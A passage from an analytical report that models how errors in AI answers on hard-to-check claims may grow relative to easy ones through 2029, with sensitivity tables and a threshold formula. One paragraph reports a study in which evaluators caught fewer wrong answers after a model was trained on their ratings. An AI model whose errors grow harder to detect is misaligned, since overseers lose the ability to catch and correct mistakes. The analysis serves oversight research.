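None of these figures directly measures how hard claims are to check. A graduate-level proof may be easy to verify in Lean, while an explanation of why a shop lost customers may be hard to check, even though asking the question takes no special education. A model can also fail a task without making a false claim. The data therefore don't show whether the share of hard-to-check claims is rising or falling.

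### An illustrative projection to 2029

The projection below shows how the main quantities interact. Several inputs are assumptions, so its results are not a forecast of actual totals.

It starts with a million claims at the end of 2026, of which 900,000 are easy to check and 100,000 are hard to check. The starting error rates are 5% for easy claims, from GPT-5's SimpleQA result with search, and 30% for hard ones, from Claude Opus 4.5's average on HalluHard with search. Both models date from 2025, so these rates are probably too high for the best current models.

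The central case assumes that the error rate falls by 50% a year for claims that are easy to check and by 20% a year for claims that are hard to check. It also assumes that the number of claims grows by 50% a year, that hard claims remain a tenth of the total, and that overseers catch 80% of the errors in easy claims and 40% of those in hard ones.

| Central case | End of 2026 | End of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
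| Claims | 1,000,000 | 3,375,000 |
| Errors in easy claims | 45,000 | 19,000 |
| Errors in hard claims | 30,000 | 51,800 |
| All errors | 75,000 | 70,800 |
| Errors per 100 claims | 7.5 | 2.1 |
| Hard share of errors | 40% | 73% |
| Undetected errors | 27,000 | 34,900 |

A person who asked for the same number and mix of claims in both years would encounter 62% fewer undetected errors. Across all users, total undetected errors would rise by 29% because users would ask for more than three times as many claims.

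The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their central values. The changes in catch rates and the hard share take effect by 2029.

| Input | Range tried | Undetected errors in 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in claims | 0% to 100% | 10,300 to 82,700 |
| Yearly fall in the hard error rate | 0% to 40% | 64,500 to 16,900 |
| Hard share of claims | 5% to 20% | 19,600 to 65,600 |
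| Share of hard errors caught | 10% to 75% | 50,500 to 16,800 |
| Share of easy errors caught | 15% to 95% | 47,200 to 32,100 |
| Yearly fall in the easy error rate | 25% to 85% | 43,900 to 31,200 |

Growth in use affects the total number of errors most, but it doesn't affect the error rate per claim, which matters more to an individual user. That rate depends mainly on how fast accuracy on hard claims improves and what share of claims are hard. The fall in errors on easy claims, which benchmarks measure best, affects the total least.

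The range for easy claims comes from AA-Omniscience. The share of wrong answers fell by roughly 25% from Claude 4.1 Opus to Fable 5.1, about a year later. Gemini 4 Carbon's result on the newer, harder version implies a fall of about 85%. Training on published questions is unlikely to explain Gemini's low share of wrong answers, because Artificial Analysis found almost no difference between 86 models' scores on the public and private questions of the new version.

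The catch rates are partly based on measurements. Only about 15% of the invented references in bioRxiv preprints were gone by journal publication, whereas an automatic link checker removed most dead links. For hard errors, evaluators in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment caught 59% of wrong answers before the model was trained on similar people's ratings, and 35% afterwards. According to Axios, Amazon claims that its filter blocks over 75% of hallucinated responses, though a vendor's figure may not hold for other kinds of work. The lowest catch rate, 10%, allows for users who barely check.

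The ranges for the remaining inputs are guesses. No public dataset tracks the error rate on hard-to-check claims over several years or counts how many such claims people request. The inputs also affect one another. A model that improves quickly will probably attract more use, and its users may check its answers less.

### When would hard errors become more numerous?

Let *g* be the yearly growth in the number of hard claims and *d* the yearly fall in their error rate. The number of hard errors rises only if

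(1 + *g*)(1 − *d*) > 1, which is the same as *g* > *d* / (1 − *d*).

If the error rate on hard claims falls by 20%, hard errors still increase if the number of hard claims grows by more than 25%. If the rate halves, they increase only if the number of claims more than doubles. The central case assumes 50% growth a year, so hard errors would decrease only if their rate fell by more than a third each year. Some models have improved faster than that on AA-Omniscience. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether progress on facts people can look up carries over to claims they can't. If the error rate on hard claims also fell by 50% a year, there would be about 11,400 undetected errors in 2029 instead of 34,900.

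The number of undetected errors also depends on the share that overseers miss. Suppose the share of hard errors they miss rises from 60% to 70% in a year, while the error rate on hard claims falls by 20%. The number of undetected hard errors will still increase if the number of hard claims grows by more than about 7%.

A shift towards simpler use would have the opposite effect. If total use grew by 50% in a year while the hard share of claims fell from 10% to 8%, the number of hard claims would grow by only 20%. If the error rate on hard claims also fell by 20%, the number of errors in them would fall by 4%.
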